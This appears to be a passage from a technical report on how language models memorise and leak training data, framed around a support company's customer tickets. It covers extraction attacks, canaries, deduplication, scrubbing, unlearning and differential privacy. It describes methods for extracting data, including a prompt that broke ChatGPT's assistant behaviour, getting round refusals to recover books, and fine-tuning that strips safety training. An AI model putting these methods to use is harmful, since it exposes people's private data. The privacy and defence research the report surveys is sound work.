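1. Before fine-tuning, set aside 500 tickets that contain phone numbers and keep them out of the training data. Pick another 500 at random from the tickets that stay in.
2. After fine-tuning, give the model the text of each training ticket up to the phone number.
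3. Have the model continue the text many times.
4. Use software to compare each continuation with the real number.
5. Repeat this with the 500 tickets that the model never trained on, and run both sets through the original model too.

The comparison with real numbers is necessary because models often invent personal data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) notes that when a sentence calls for an email address, a model asked to complete it almost always writes something that looks like one. The study therefore counted only addresses that appeared in the training data. On average, the model GPT-J-6B output 374 such addresses in response to 5,000 prompts containing no personal details.

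The unseen tickets show how often a match happens by luck. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, using Pythia 2.8B, an open model whose training data included the published emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of an email and checked whether it could exactly produce the next 50, or about 38 words. They estimated that in 500,000 attempts per email, the model would have at least a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once for 4.4 percent of the Enron emails and 0.3 percent of emails it had never trained on. The unseen emails came from a spam collection, though, and spam may be harder to guess than office mail. The company's comparison would be fairer because both sets contain its own tickets.

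A test with no matches doesn't prove that the model is safe. If none of the 500 training tickets yields its number, up to 0.6 percent of the 50,000 tickets, or 300, could still be vulnerable (at 95 percent confidence). *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (Yash More, 2024) found that small changes to a prompt extract different text, and that combining several attacks can double the amount recovered.

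### The chance of success over many attempts

A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If one attempt produces a particular string with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts produce it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for a password passing along a chain of agents. With p = 0.1 percent, the chance of producing the string at least once is about 1 percent in ten attempts and 63 percent in 1,000. It takes 2,302 attempts to reach 90 percent.

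A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate p without making all these attempts, by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. If the model writes a ten-digit phone number one digit at a time and gives each correct digit a probability of one half, p is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent.

Many published tests make only one attempt, in which the model always chooses its most probable token. This can miss a passage because of a single word. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, the correct token was the model's second choice at one point, so this test failed. Random sampling produced the whole passage with a probability of 16.2 percent. The difference was large across 10,000 Enron emails:

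| Model | Extracted in one attempt with the most probable tokens | Most that repeated sampling could extract |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

Limiting each customer to ten attempts would reduce the risk in the phone number example to 1 percent, but an attacker with a hundred accounts could make 1,000 attempts, which would bring the risk back to 63 percent. The attacker also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, though calling a phone number may be enough to check it.

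### From planted canaries to ChatGPT

In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and others published a method for measuring memorisation with canaries. As Hayes and colleagues describe it, the tester plants a canary, which is a made-up secret, in the training data, then ranks all its possible values by the probability the trained model assigns them. The attacker in this test knows the secret's format. A secret of nine random digits has a billion possible values, so an attacker would need about 500 million guesses on average if the model had learned nothing about it. If the real value ranks 1,000th, an attacker who guesses in ranked order needs only 1,000. According to Nemecek and colleagues, this early work found that memorisation begins early in training and persists despite common measures against overfitting.

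The next step was to recover real text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, presented at a security conference in 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) extracted about 600 exact passages from OpenAI's GPT-2 by querying it. Each passage came from only one document, although a document can repeat a string many times. The passages were a tiny fraction of the training data, but they included a researcher's contact details.

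In 2022, Carlini and others used prompts of 50 to 500 tokens to measure what makes extraction easier. Nemecek and colleagues summarise the result as a log-linear relationship with model size, repetition and prompt length, meaning that each tenfold increase in one of these factors raises the extractable share by roughly the same amount. Developers remove duplicates before training because repetition makes extraction easier.

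An attacker who doesn't know the text that precedes a memorized passage recovers less training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) compared prompting with the correct preceding text and prompting with random text on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model. Given the correct preceding text, the model reproduced 5,010 of the passages tested. It reproduced only 1,799 of these in response to random prompts, even after generating several hundred billion tokens. It reproduced another 618 passages only in response to random prompts, so a test that supplies the preceding text can miss some leaks.

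The same paper also tested ChatGPT with random prompts. Only 0.02 percent of its output tokens belonged to 50-token passages that also appeared in a large collection of web text, compared with 0.85 percent for a presumably comparable OpenAI model without chat training.

The researchers then found an unusual prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chat assistant. Their own account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, reports that the prompt made the model output training data about 150 times as often. In the strongest configuration, over 5 percent of the output was copied word for word from the training data. The researchers recovered several megabytes of this data for about $200, including a real person's email address and phone number. Blocking the prompt would stop this attack, but the memorized text would remain in the model's weights. The 2025 published version, *Scalable Extraction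 of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues), describes two attacks that undo a model's safety training and recover thousands of training examples.

The researchers did all this without knowing the training data, but they needed about ten terabytes of web text to confirm which output was real. An attacker who extracts apparent customer records from a support assistant has no such collection to check them against.

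### Books from commercial models

Commercial models can reproduce much longer texts. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from four models between August and September 2025. They supplied only a short opening passage, then repeatedly asked the model to continue. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their results for the first *Harry Potter* novel:

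| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a ranking. They also had to get around refusals in Claude and GPT-4.1. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10 percent or less. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and the attack failed at the first step.

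GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it may have memorised more, and starting at later chapters could reveal that text. The model also sometimes fulfilled a request it had refused earlier.

Further training can remove much of a model's protection against reproducing its training data. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, measured the share of a book's words that a model could reproduce in matches of five words or more. The original version of Llama 3.1 405B reached 92 percent, while the version trained to follow instructions reached 10.5 to 24.5 percent, depending on the book. After the researchers fine-tuned that second version on novels by Haruki Murakami, it reached 49.7 to 80.3 percent on books by other authors. The attacker needed plot summaries and the ability to fine-tune the model, but none of the target book's text.

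These percentages come from a less strict measure than Ahmed and colleagues used. In the main experiments, which tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, about three quarters of the recovered words were in matches of only five to nine words. But some passages ran to more than 460 words, which chance cannot explain. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. The recovered text therefore probably came from the models' original training.

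An attacker who has the weights needs even less information. *Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) used no knowledge of the training data and reached extraction rates of up to 22.2 percent on Llama 2 70B. It reached 18.8 percent on the instruction-trained Llama 3 70B after fine-tuning the model to weaken its safety training. The attack requires a copy of the model, so a customer who can only write to the support assistant can't carry it out.

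### Personal data from fine-tuned models

The experiment most like the support assistant's situation is in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and assigned them to invented people with names, email addresses, cities and birth dates. They then extended each question into a conversation that used these details, for example to draft an email to a doctor. Because the people were invented, the model could only have learned their details from these conversations.

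The attacker knows a person's name, can see the model's token probabilities and ranks guesses at their email address. With Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on the medical conversations, the correct address was among the top 50 guesses for 15.85 percent of people. The figure was already 7.88 percent before fine-tuning, because email addresses often contain the owner's name, so only the difference of about 8 percentage points is evidence of memorisation. For the top five guesses, fine-tuning raised the share from 2.54 to 4.64 percent.

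Additional information raised the top-50 figure to about 21 percent, almost regardless of its content. Generic text in the style of the training data, with no facts about the person, worked as well as the person's whole conversation with the private details removed. An attacker who knows what the company's tickets look like may therefore need to know little about the customer.

Birth dates were much safer, at under 3 percent in every test. Larger models leaked more email addresses. When the attacker had a summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning lowered the top-five figure by 0.6 percentage points for a 3-billion-parameter model, but raised it by 4.8 points for the 7-billion model and 13.8 points for a 14-billion one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model that Furukawa and Oprea could reach only through Google's service, also leaked email addresses. Its top-50 figure rose from 5.45 to 13.18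 percent when the attacker knew only the name.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) studied an attacker who has a redacted copy of the training data, perhaps from a court case. They fine-tuned models on 10,000 Enron emails. A diffusion model, which can fill gaps using the text on both sides, recovered 40.5 percent of the email addresses, compared with 35.9 percent for an ordinary model that received only the preceding text. The ordinary model outperformed the diffusion model when the attacker also used the following text to choose among the ordinary model's guesses.

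The rates for private tickets would probably be lower than these. The Enron emails have been public for years, so the models may have learned some of the addresses before fine-tuning. Furukawa and Oprea used invented people to avoid this problem.

### How a customer's record differs from a famous book

The book results show how much a model can store, but not how likely it is to reveal one customer's ticket. *Harry Potter* has been copied and quoted all over the web, while a ticket may exist only in the company's files. Liu and colleagues found that models reproduced more of the books with more reader ratings on Goodreads (a correlation of 0.70). Ahmed and colleagues extracted none of *The Duchess War*, a much less famous novel, from any of the four models, although it is in a book collection that developers have often used for training.

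However, the model may see the details in a ticket more often than the company expects. A phone number in an email signature appears in every message of a long thread. Fine-tuning also usually goes through the data several times. In both studies of personal data, the main models had gone through the training data five times. The invented people in Furukawa and Oprea's study could also appear in more than one conversation. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) varies the number of repetitions to separate the effect of repetition from other effects.

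The company can measure the risk for its own model by planting canaries. Before fine-tuning, it could add 200 invented tickets with random phone numbers, 100 of them once and the other 100 ten times each. If the model later gives one of these numbers far more often than chance, it must have learned the number from the tickets. The results for the tickets added once would show the risk for a customer who wrote only once.

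If the assistant refuses every request for a planted number, the company still doesn't know whether the model's weights contain it. A company that runs an open model itself can instead calculate the probability the model assigns to each planted number. This may be impossible with a supplier's model. The Gemini service that Furukawa and Oprea used showed only the 20 most probable next tokens and couldn't calculate the probability of a number the tester supplied. The company would then have to sample repeatedly with varied prompts, and if none produced the number, it would know only that those prompts had failed.

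## Removing duplicates and personal details before training

Before cleaning its old tickets for fine-tuning, the company should consider whether the assistant needs to be trained on them. It could instead use retrieval, which means keeping the tickets in a database and having software look up a few relevant ones for each new question.

### Looking records up instead of training on them

With retrieval, software outside the model can check who is asking before it fetches a ticket, and the company can erase a ticket by deleting it. But every request requires a search, which takes time, and the fetched tickets make each model call longer and more expensive. The assistant may also answer badly if the search misses the right ticket. Staff have to keep the permissions correct, and a fetched ticket can leak like anything else in the context.

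Fine-tuning costs more at the start, but the assistant can then use the company's tone and the usual fixes for common faults without searching. However, everyone who writes to the assistant uses the same weights, so the weights can't have separate permissions for each customer.

Individual customers' details should be kept in the database and out of the training data. They change, so an address memorised from a 2021 ticket may be wrong as well as private. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues write in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) that medical records and bank passwords should never be in training data. The company could still teach the assistant tone and procedure, for instance with replies that staff write to invented customers. If it uses real tickets, it has to clean them first.

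### Finding exact and near duplicates

The usual first step is deduplication, which removes repeated text. To find exact repeats, Lee and colleagues used a suffix array. The software joins all the documents into one long text and takes every suffix, meaning the text from each position to the end. It then sorts the suffixes alphabetically. For the word "banana", the sorted list is:

a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

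A suffix array lists every suffix of a text (the stretch from each position to the end) in alphabetical order, which puts repeated text side by side. In "banana", the suffixes "ana" and "anana" are neighbors in the list because both begin with "ana", which occurs twice in the word. One pass through the list finds every repeat, without comparing each document with all the others. Lee and colleagues used this method to remove repeated passages of at least 50 tokens.

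This misses documents that differ by a word here and there. For those, they used MinHash, which estimates how many short runs of words two documents share. Suppose two tickets read:

- "my order arrived late and the box was damaged"
- "my order arrived late and the lid was damaged"

Each ticket has eight pairs of neighbouring words. Six pairs appear in both tickets, and there are ten different pairs in total, so their Jaccard similarity is 6/10, or 0.6. To avoid comparing full lists, the software uses a hash function to give every pair a random-looking number and records the smallest number in each ticket. The chance that both tickets have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so repeating this with many hash functions gives a good estimate of the similarity.

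With the settings Lee and colleagues used, two documents with similarity s became candidates for removal with probability 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰. This is 99.5 percent at a similarity of 0.8, 30 percent at 0.7 and under 2 percent at 0.6. They also compared runs of five words instead of pairs, which would lower the similarity of the two tickets to 0.25. A single changed word can therefore prevent short tickets from being detected as duplicates.

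### What deduplication achieved

Lee and colleagues tested deduplication on C4, a large collection of web pages in which one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original and deduplicated versions, then had each model write 100,000 samples without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9 percent of the model's output was part of 50-token passages copied from the training data. Deduplication reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.2 percent without making the models worse at predicting new text.

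Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models reproduced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. In a million samples, a model trained on the original C4 dataset reproduced 1,427,212 different training passages of 400 characters, while a model trained on a deduplicated version reproduced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. Doubling the number of passes through the data had a similar effect to repeating text, roughly tripling the number of reproductions.

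Deduplication worked less well for the most repeated text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found no benefit for passages that had originally appeared more than about 100 times, perhaps because the software missed some near-duplicates.

More recent work supports that explanation. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted 100-token passages in training data together with altered copies. A copy with 10 percent of its tokens replaced added 60 to 65 percent as much memorisation as an exact copy, depending on the model. By that measure, five lightly edited versions of a complaint would add about as much memorisation as three exact copies. Paraphrases added 13 to 34 percent as much as an exact copy, and more when they shared more words with the original.

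Standard methods for removing duplicates leave many near-copies behind. Shilov and colleagues examined passages with about 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama, a public training set whose makers had already removed similar documents. They estimated that also removing repeated 50-token passages would still leave about 2,500 near-copies of each, with up to 20 tokens changed. The models they tested had fewer than 3 billion parameters, and larger ones might respond more to shared meaning.

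Near-duplicates also make tests for memorisation less reliable. One common measure, self-influence, is how much a record affects the model's predictions for that same record. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) warns that this measure can be inadequate when near-duplicates are present. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), researchers removed documents with a similarity of 0.8 or more and retrained the model. When less similar versions of a record remained, a membership test wrongly identified 92 to 99 percent of absent records as training data. After an erasure request, the company could conclude from such a test that a deleted ticket was still in the training set when only similar tickets were.

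### One phone number in fifty tickets

If a customer writes fifty tickets about different problems and gives the same phone number in each, MinHash finds no near-duplicates because the tickets have little else in common. The suffix array finds the repeated number, but its ten digits fall far below the 50-token threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the number would also remove greetings and other ordinary phrases. Exact matching helps only if the number is part of a long signature that the customer never changes.

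*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) gives the similar example of a company credit card number that employees share repeatedly. The number remains private no matter how often they repeat it, and the messages containing it may not resemble each other.

One remedy is to remove records that repeat a personal detail, and *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) tested this with email addresses. The support company could lose 49 of the customer's fifty tickets this way. It would keep more of the text by matching the tickets against its customer database, as a DLP scanner can do with outgoing text, and replacing every phone number and address it finds. This would still miss the details of people who aren't in the database, such as a neighbour who accepted a parcel.

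### Scrubbing and rewriting

Scrubbing software looks for names, numbers and addresses and replaces them with placeholders or invented values. It can remove only what its detector finds. If a phone number appears fifty times in the training data and the detector misses one occurrence in ten at random, about five copies will remain.

Many private facts have no fixed format for a scrubber to detect. In an example from *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Alice tells Bob that she is getting divorced. Deleting her message would still leave Bob's reply, which asks about custody of her children, and his message to Charlie about the divorce. A scrubber would have to connect all three messages to remove the information.

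Rewriting goes further. A language model writes a new version of each record, and the company trains on that version. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, compared this with other defences on 5,000 artificial medical records. They added 100 invented patients, each with a made-up drug name as a canary, and included each patient's record between one and 64 times. After training, they gave the model a patient's record up to the drug name and checked whether it ranked the right name first among 6,301 candidates:

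| Treatment | Right name ranked first, Qwen3.5 4B | Right name ranked first, gpt-oss 20B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86% | 73% |
| Scrubbing | 87% | 68% |
| Goldfish, which skips about a quarter of the tokens when training | 53% | 37% |
| Rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Rewriting by GPT-5.5, with instructions to replace rare details | 5% | 1% |
| Differential privacy | 0% | 0% |

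Scrubbing did badly in this test because the secret was a drug name, which the scrubber isn't designed to remove. The test shows that scrubbing leaves such facts exposed, but it doesn't measure how well scrubbing protects phone numbers. In a published example, the scrubber also left the patient's date of birth in place.

The results also show that a single copy isn't always safe. Kandpal and colleagues found that models rarely reproduced text that appeared only once, but their models generated text without a prompt. When Zhao and colleagues supplied the start of the record, the Qwen model fine-tuned in the ordinary way produced a drug name that appeared in one training record 16 percent of the time. For gpt-oss, the rate was about one in 37,000. With 64 copies, the rates were 99 percent for Qwen and 69 percent for gpt-oss.

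Differential privacy protected the drug names best, but it left the model worse at predicting similar medical records than most other treatments did. Rewriting with instructions to replace rare details did little harm to these predictions by comparison. Predicting records well is not the same as answering a customer well, however. The model without fine-tuning made the worst predictions, but it had no records to look up, so this doesn't show how retrieval would have done.

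Rewriting has several drawbacks for the support company:

- **It gives no guarantee.** The rewriter handles each copy separately and has to remove the secret every time. For one patient with 16 copies, the Qwen model still produced the drug name 0.5 percent of the time.
- **It can change facts the assistant needs.** In one record, GPT-5.5 replaced a heart bypass with a different procedure. If it did the same to a rare fault code, the assistant would learn the wrong repair.
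- **The rewriter reads the original tickets.** Using GPT-5.5 means sending them to OpenAI, where several of the researchers work. A small model on the company's own computers avoids this but protects less. With Qwen3.5 4B as the rewriter, the right drug name still ranked first for 24 percent of patients on the Qwen model.

The company can have another language model check the rewritten tickets before training. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the checking model's privacy scores closely matched the leakage the researchers later measured (a correlation of 0.89). Its quality scores were misleading, because models trained on the rewrites it rated higher tended to be less capable (a correlation of −0.64).

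### When an attacker has a redacted copy

Redacting tickets after training doesn't protect details the model has already learned. Wang and Asokan used a redacted copy of the Enron emails to attack models that had trained on the unredacted text. Having a diffusion model fill the gaps recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many personal details as prompting it with only the text before each gap.

The diffusion model LLaDA correctly filled in 28.9 percent of the missing phone numbers after fine-tuning, compared with 0.3 percent before, so it had learned them from the emails. In another 12.4 percent of cases, it got at most two tokens wrong, which would leave an attacker few numbers to try. Later training on general instructions reduced recovery of email addresses but had little effect on phone numbers.

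If a court or regulator might require the company to release redacted tickets, the company should redact them before training and train only on the redacted version. It should also be careful about sharing a redacted copy while a model trained on the originals is still in use.

### Blocking exact copies in the output

After training a model, a company could compare each answer with the training data and block exact matches. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that blocked every exact copy. The models still leaked training text in slightly altered form, sometimes in response to ordinary prompts.

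A model can be more likely to produce slightly altered versions of a passage, taken together, than the exact text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model produced the exact continuation with a probability of 14.3 percent, and two nearly identical versions with a combined probability of 21.5 percent. A filter that blocked only the exact continuation would let both altered versions through. On Wikipedia text, they could extract 1.42 percent of passages from OLMo 2 32B when they counted only exact copies, and 2.57 percent when they also counted near-copies.

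The filter also leaves the weights as they were. Anyone who obtains a copy of the model can run it without the filter.

### What unlearning can and can't do

Unlearning methods change a trained model's weights to remove the influence of particular records without retraining from scratch. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that selective forgetting is possible, but that most methods trade off completeness, robustness and practicality.

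Text that a model seems to have forgotten may still be recoverable. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, found that a conversation could often recover knowledge that seemed to be gone when tested with single questions. Stronger unlearning often made the model's behaviour rigid without erasing the knowledge. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, cite experiments in which light fine-tuning on loosely related public text restored the forgotten passages. They also built a model that revealed a secret verbatim in response to one special prompt, although standard audits had found nothing.

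The data of a customer with fifty tickets is particularly hard to unlearn. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) found that most methods fail to remove a record's full influence when similar records were also in the training data. Unlearning can also damage closely related knowledge that the company wants to keep. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that common benchmarks can miss this damage because they test only distant subjects.

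For the support assistant, it is safer to keep the original model and the cleaned tickets, delete everything about the customer from the tickets, and fine-tune the original model again. This costs far less than training a whole model, and one run could cover a month's erasure requests. Until that run finishes, the old weights may still contain the customer's details.

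## Training with differential privacy

Scrubbing and rewriting protect only the details that the software finds. Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one training record can change the model, whatever the record contains, so it doesn't depend on finding those details. It gives a mathematical guarantee, but it makes the model worse, sometimes much worse, and the guarantee often covers less than people assume.

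### The definition

DP compares two datasets that are identical except that one has an extra record, such as Ana's ticket. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could produce many different models. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

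Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S could be the set of models that give Ana's phone number when asked. Suppose that without her ticket, training would produce such a model by chance once in a million runs. With ε (epsilon) at 5 and δ (delta) at 0.00001, adding her ticket could raise this to at most about 158 in a million. The factor e^ε is about 148, and δ adds another 10 in a million. The factor would be about 2.7 at an epsilon of 1 and almost 3,000 at an epsilon of 8.

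Delta (δ) allows for rare failures, and it has to be very small. A procedure that published each ticket in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. With 50,000 tickets and a δ of 0.00001, such a procedure would have a 39 percent chance of publishing at least one ticket.

### How DP-SGD works

Developers usually train models by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The software takes a small batch of examples and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight so that the model predicts those examples better. It changes the weights slightly and repeats this with another batch. DP-SGD adds two operations, clipping and noise:

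1. The software picks a random batch, including each ticket with the same small probability.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for every ticket in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient g to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖). If C is 1, a ticket whose gradient has length 4 keeps the direction of its gradient but only a quarter of the length.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum, and divides by the batch size.
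5. It uses the result to update the weights, then starts again with a new batch.

Clipping limits the effect of Ana's ticket on the sum to at most C, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. A greeting that appears in thousands of tickets still has an effect, because many gradients push in the same direction. Larger batches help because the signal that the tickets share grows with the batch while the noise stays the same.

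Each update reveals a little more about the data, so the software must also track the total privacy loss, which is called privacy accounting. It calculates epsilon from the noise level σ, the chance that a ticket enters a batch, the number of updates and the chosen delta. The developer usually chooses epsilon first, and the software then calculates the noise needed.

### A record is not a person

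The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If the company protects each ticket separately, a customer who wrote fifty tickets gets much weaker protection than one who wrote a single ticket. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this type of guarantee *event-level privacy* in its glossary, where the two datasets differ in one event, such as a transaction or a row.

If training protects one record with an epsilon of ε, it protects k records together with an epsilon of kε, a property called group privacy. At an epsilon of 5 per record, the customer with fifty tickets has an epsilon of 250, which is too high to be a useful limit. The number of records per person often varies this widely in real data. In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender had two emails in the training set, but one had 5,049.

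A company can protect each person equally by limiting how many records it keeps per person and setting the noise to match that limit. It can also pick people instead of records for each batch, average each person's gradients and clip the average. Chua and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2, a small older model. With up to ten emails per sender, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 19.5 without DP to 28.5 at an epsilon of 8 per sender and 35.2 at an epsilon of 1. Keeping each sender's longest emails worked slightly better than choosing emails at random.

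Grouping tickets by author doesn't account for the people mentioned in them. If three customers give the same neighbour's phone number for deliveries, the number appears in three people's records. In *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025) propose protecting each secret across all the records that contain it. They chose examples so that no secret appeared too often, and needed about an eighth of the noise that DP-SGD required on the whole dataset. However, someone has to list the secrets first, which brings back the problem of finding them. The method also assumes that the organisation owns the secrets and doesn't mind people knowing that they exist, which fits a trading firm's source code better than customers' complaints.

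### Contact details repeated up to fifty times

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how repetition affects the extraction of training data. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on 75,000 examples of ordinary tasks, plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers that served as canaries. Each canary appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. After training, they gave each model the text before a canary and checked whether it produced the canary.

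They compared ordinary training, training with clipping but no noise, and DP-SGD at an epsilon of 5. The table shows the lowest number of copies tested at which at least half of the canaries came out:

| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping only | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | Not reached |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | Not reached |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | Not reached |
| VaultGemma 1B | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

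With ordinary training, Llama revealed 16 percent of the canaries that appeared five times and 95 percent of those that appeared twenty times. Clipping alone was unreliable because it delayed extraction from Llama and Gemma 2 but raised the extraction rate for Gemma 3 from 62 to 83 percent when canaries appeared fifty times.

With DP-SGD, none of the four models revealed a canary at any number of copies in 9,600 attempts, counting three training runs per model. Ten random samples per canary also revealed none. The privacy guarantee doesn't explain this result for the most repeated canaries, because its epsilon of 5 applied to single examples and rises to 250 for fifty copies. The noise protected these canaries better in practice than the guarantee implies. Zhao and colleagues' work with medical records also found that DP-SGD, at an epsilon of 8, still resisted extraction at 64 copies. A better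 attack might still succeed, and larger models may behave differently.

The table shouldn't be used to choose a safe number of copies, because leakage also depends on the training settings. When Noor and colleagues chose settings separately for each model and used ordinary training, all four models revealed between 69 and 96 percent of the canaries that appeared ten times. Gemma 3, which had revealed almost none of the ten-copy canaries with the table's settings, revealed about 30 percent of those that appeared only once, though this varied widely between runs.

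These separately tuned runs also show what DP costs. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gives about 33 percent. Another was to list all the personal data in a passage exactly:

| Model | Sentence task, ordinary | Sentence task, ε = 5 | Personal data task, ordinary | Personal data task, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5% | 47.2% | 94.6% | 45.9% |
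| Gemma 2 2B | 87.2% | 79.2% | 97.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 80.6% | 72.4% | 95.0% | 69.7% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 59.9% | 36.7% | 92.2% | 61.3% |

The performance loss depends heavily on the model and the settings. Gemma 3 lost 8 percentage points on the sentence task here, but 17 in the runs where every model used the same settings. Those runs used batches of 64, which is very small for DP-SGD, so they may overstate the loss. Relaxing epsilon from 3 to 8 recovered less than 5 points on any task, and no canary leaked at either value. If the company had to use one of these models, it would gain little by choosing the weaker guarantee of epsilon 8.

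### How hard a secret must be to guess

An attacker can sometimes guess a secret without the model, and DP can only limit how much the model helps. Che and colleagues calculate how unpredictable a secret must be for a given epsilon to protect it. They measure unpredictability by min-entropy, H = −log₂(p), where p is the probability of the secret's most likely value. A random four-digit PIN has a min-entropy of log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. If one person in ten chose 1234, the min-entropy of people's PINs would be at most 3.3 bits.

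The calculation applies to pure DP, where delta is zero. Without the model, an attacker with m guesses succeeds with probability at most m × 2^(−H). Pure DP multiplies this by at most e^ε. To keep the risk at or below a chosen level t, which can be at most one half, it is therefore enough that

e^ε × m × 2^(−H) ≤ t, or H ≥ ε × log₂(e) + log₂(m/t).

With an epsilon of 5, one guess and a risk of 1 percent, the secret needs about 13.9 bits (7.21 + 6.64). The random PIN falls slightly short, because the limit on its risk is about 1.5 percent. A random 128-bit key passes easily. These limits hold no matter how many questions the attacker asks the model, or in what form, because m counts only the final guesses.

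Repetition uses up this margin quickly. With k copies, group privacy replaces ε with kε, so each extra copy adds 7.2 bits to the requirement:

| Random secret | Min-entropy | Copies covered at a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 13.3 bits | None |
| Ten-digit phone number | 33.2 bits | Up to 3 |
| 128-bit key | 128 bits | Up to 16 |

Fifty copies would require about 367 bits, far more than the key has. Prior knowledge also makes a secret easier to guess. For example, an attacker who knows the first six digits of a customer's phone number needs only the last four, which are no harder to guess than a four-digit PIN.

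A secret that fails the test won't necessarily leak, as Noor and colleagues' results at fifty copies show. But Che and colleagues prove that, for uniformly random secrets, the threshold can't be lowered for pure DP in general, because below it some training procedure with the same epsilon leaks the secret at a rate above t.

DP-SGD gives approximate DP, with a delta above zero, so these numbers are an illustration and not a guarantee for a real model. For one copy, the difference is small because delta is just added to the risk. For k copies, the standard conversion multiplies delta by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With an epsilon of 5 and a delta of 0.00001, the added risk is 0.15 percent for two copies and 22 percent for three. From four copies on, it exceeds 100 percent, so the guarantee no longer limits the risk. Tighter calculations exist for DP-SGD, and a developer can also choose a much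 smaller delta, but they can't assume that the guarantee still holds for the key's sixteen copies.

The threshold also affects how to test a model. Che and colleagues fine-tuned a small model with DP at an epsilon of 4 and found that guessing without access to the fine-tuned model reproduced 32 percent of the canaries below the threshold for a 10 percent risk, so extracting one of these canaries would not prove that the model learned it in training. Guessing reproduced none of the 39 canaries above the threshold, so testers should use long random values as canaries.

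### Audits that miss extractable text

Many audits look for memorisation by measuring loss, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. These audits can overestimate or underestimate memorisation.

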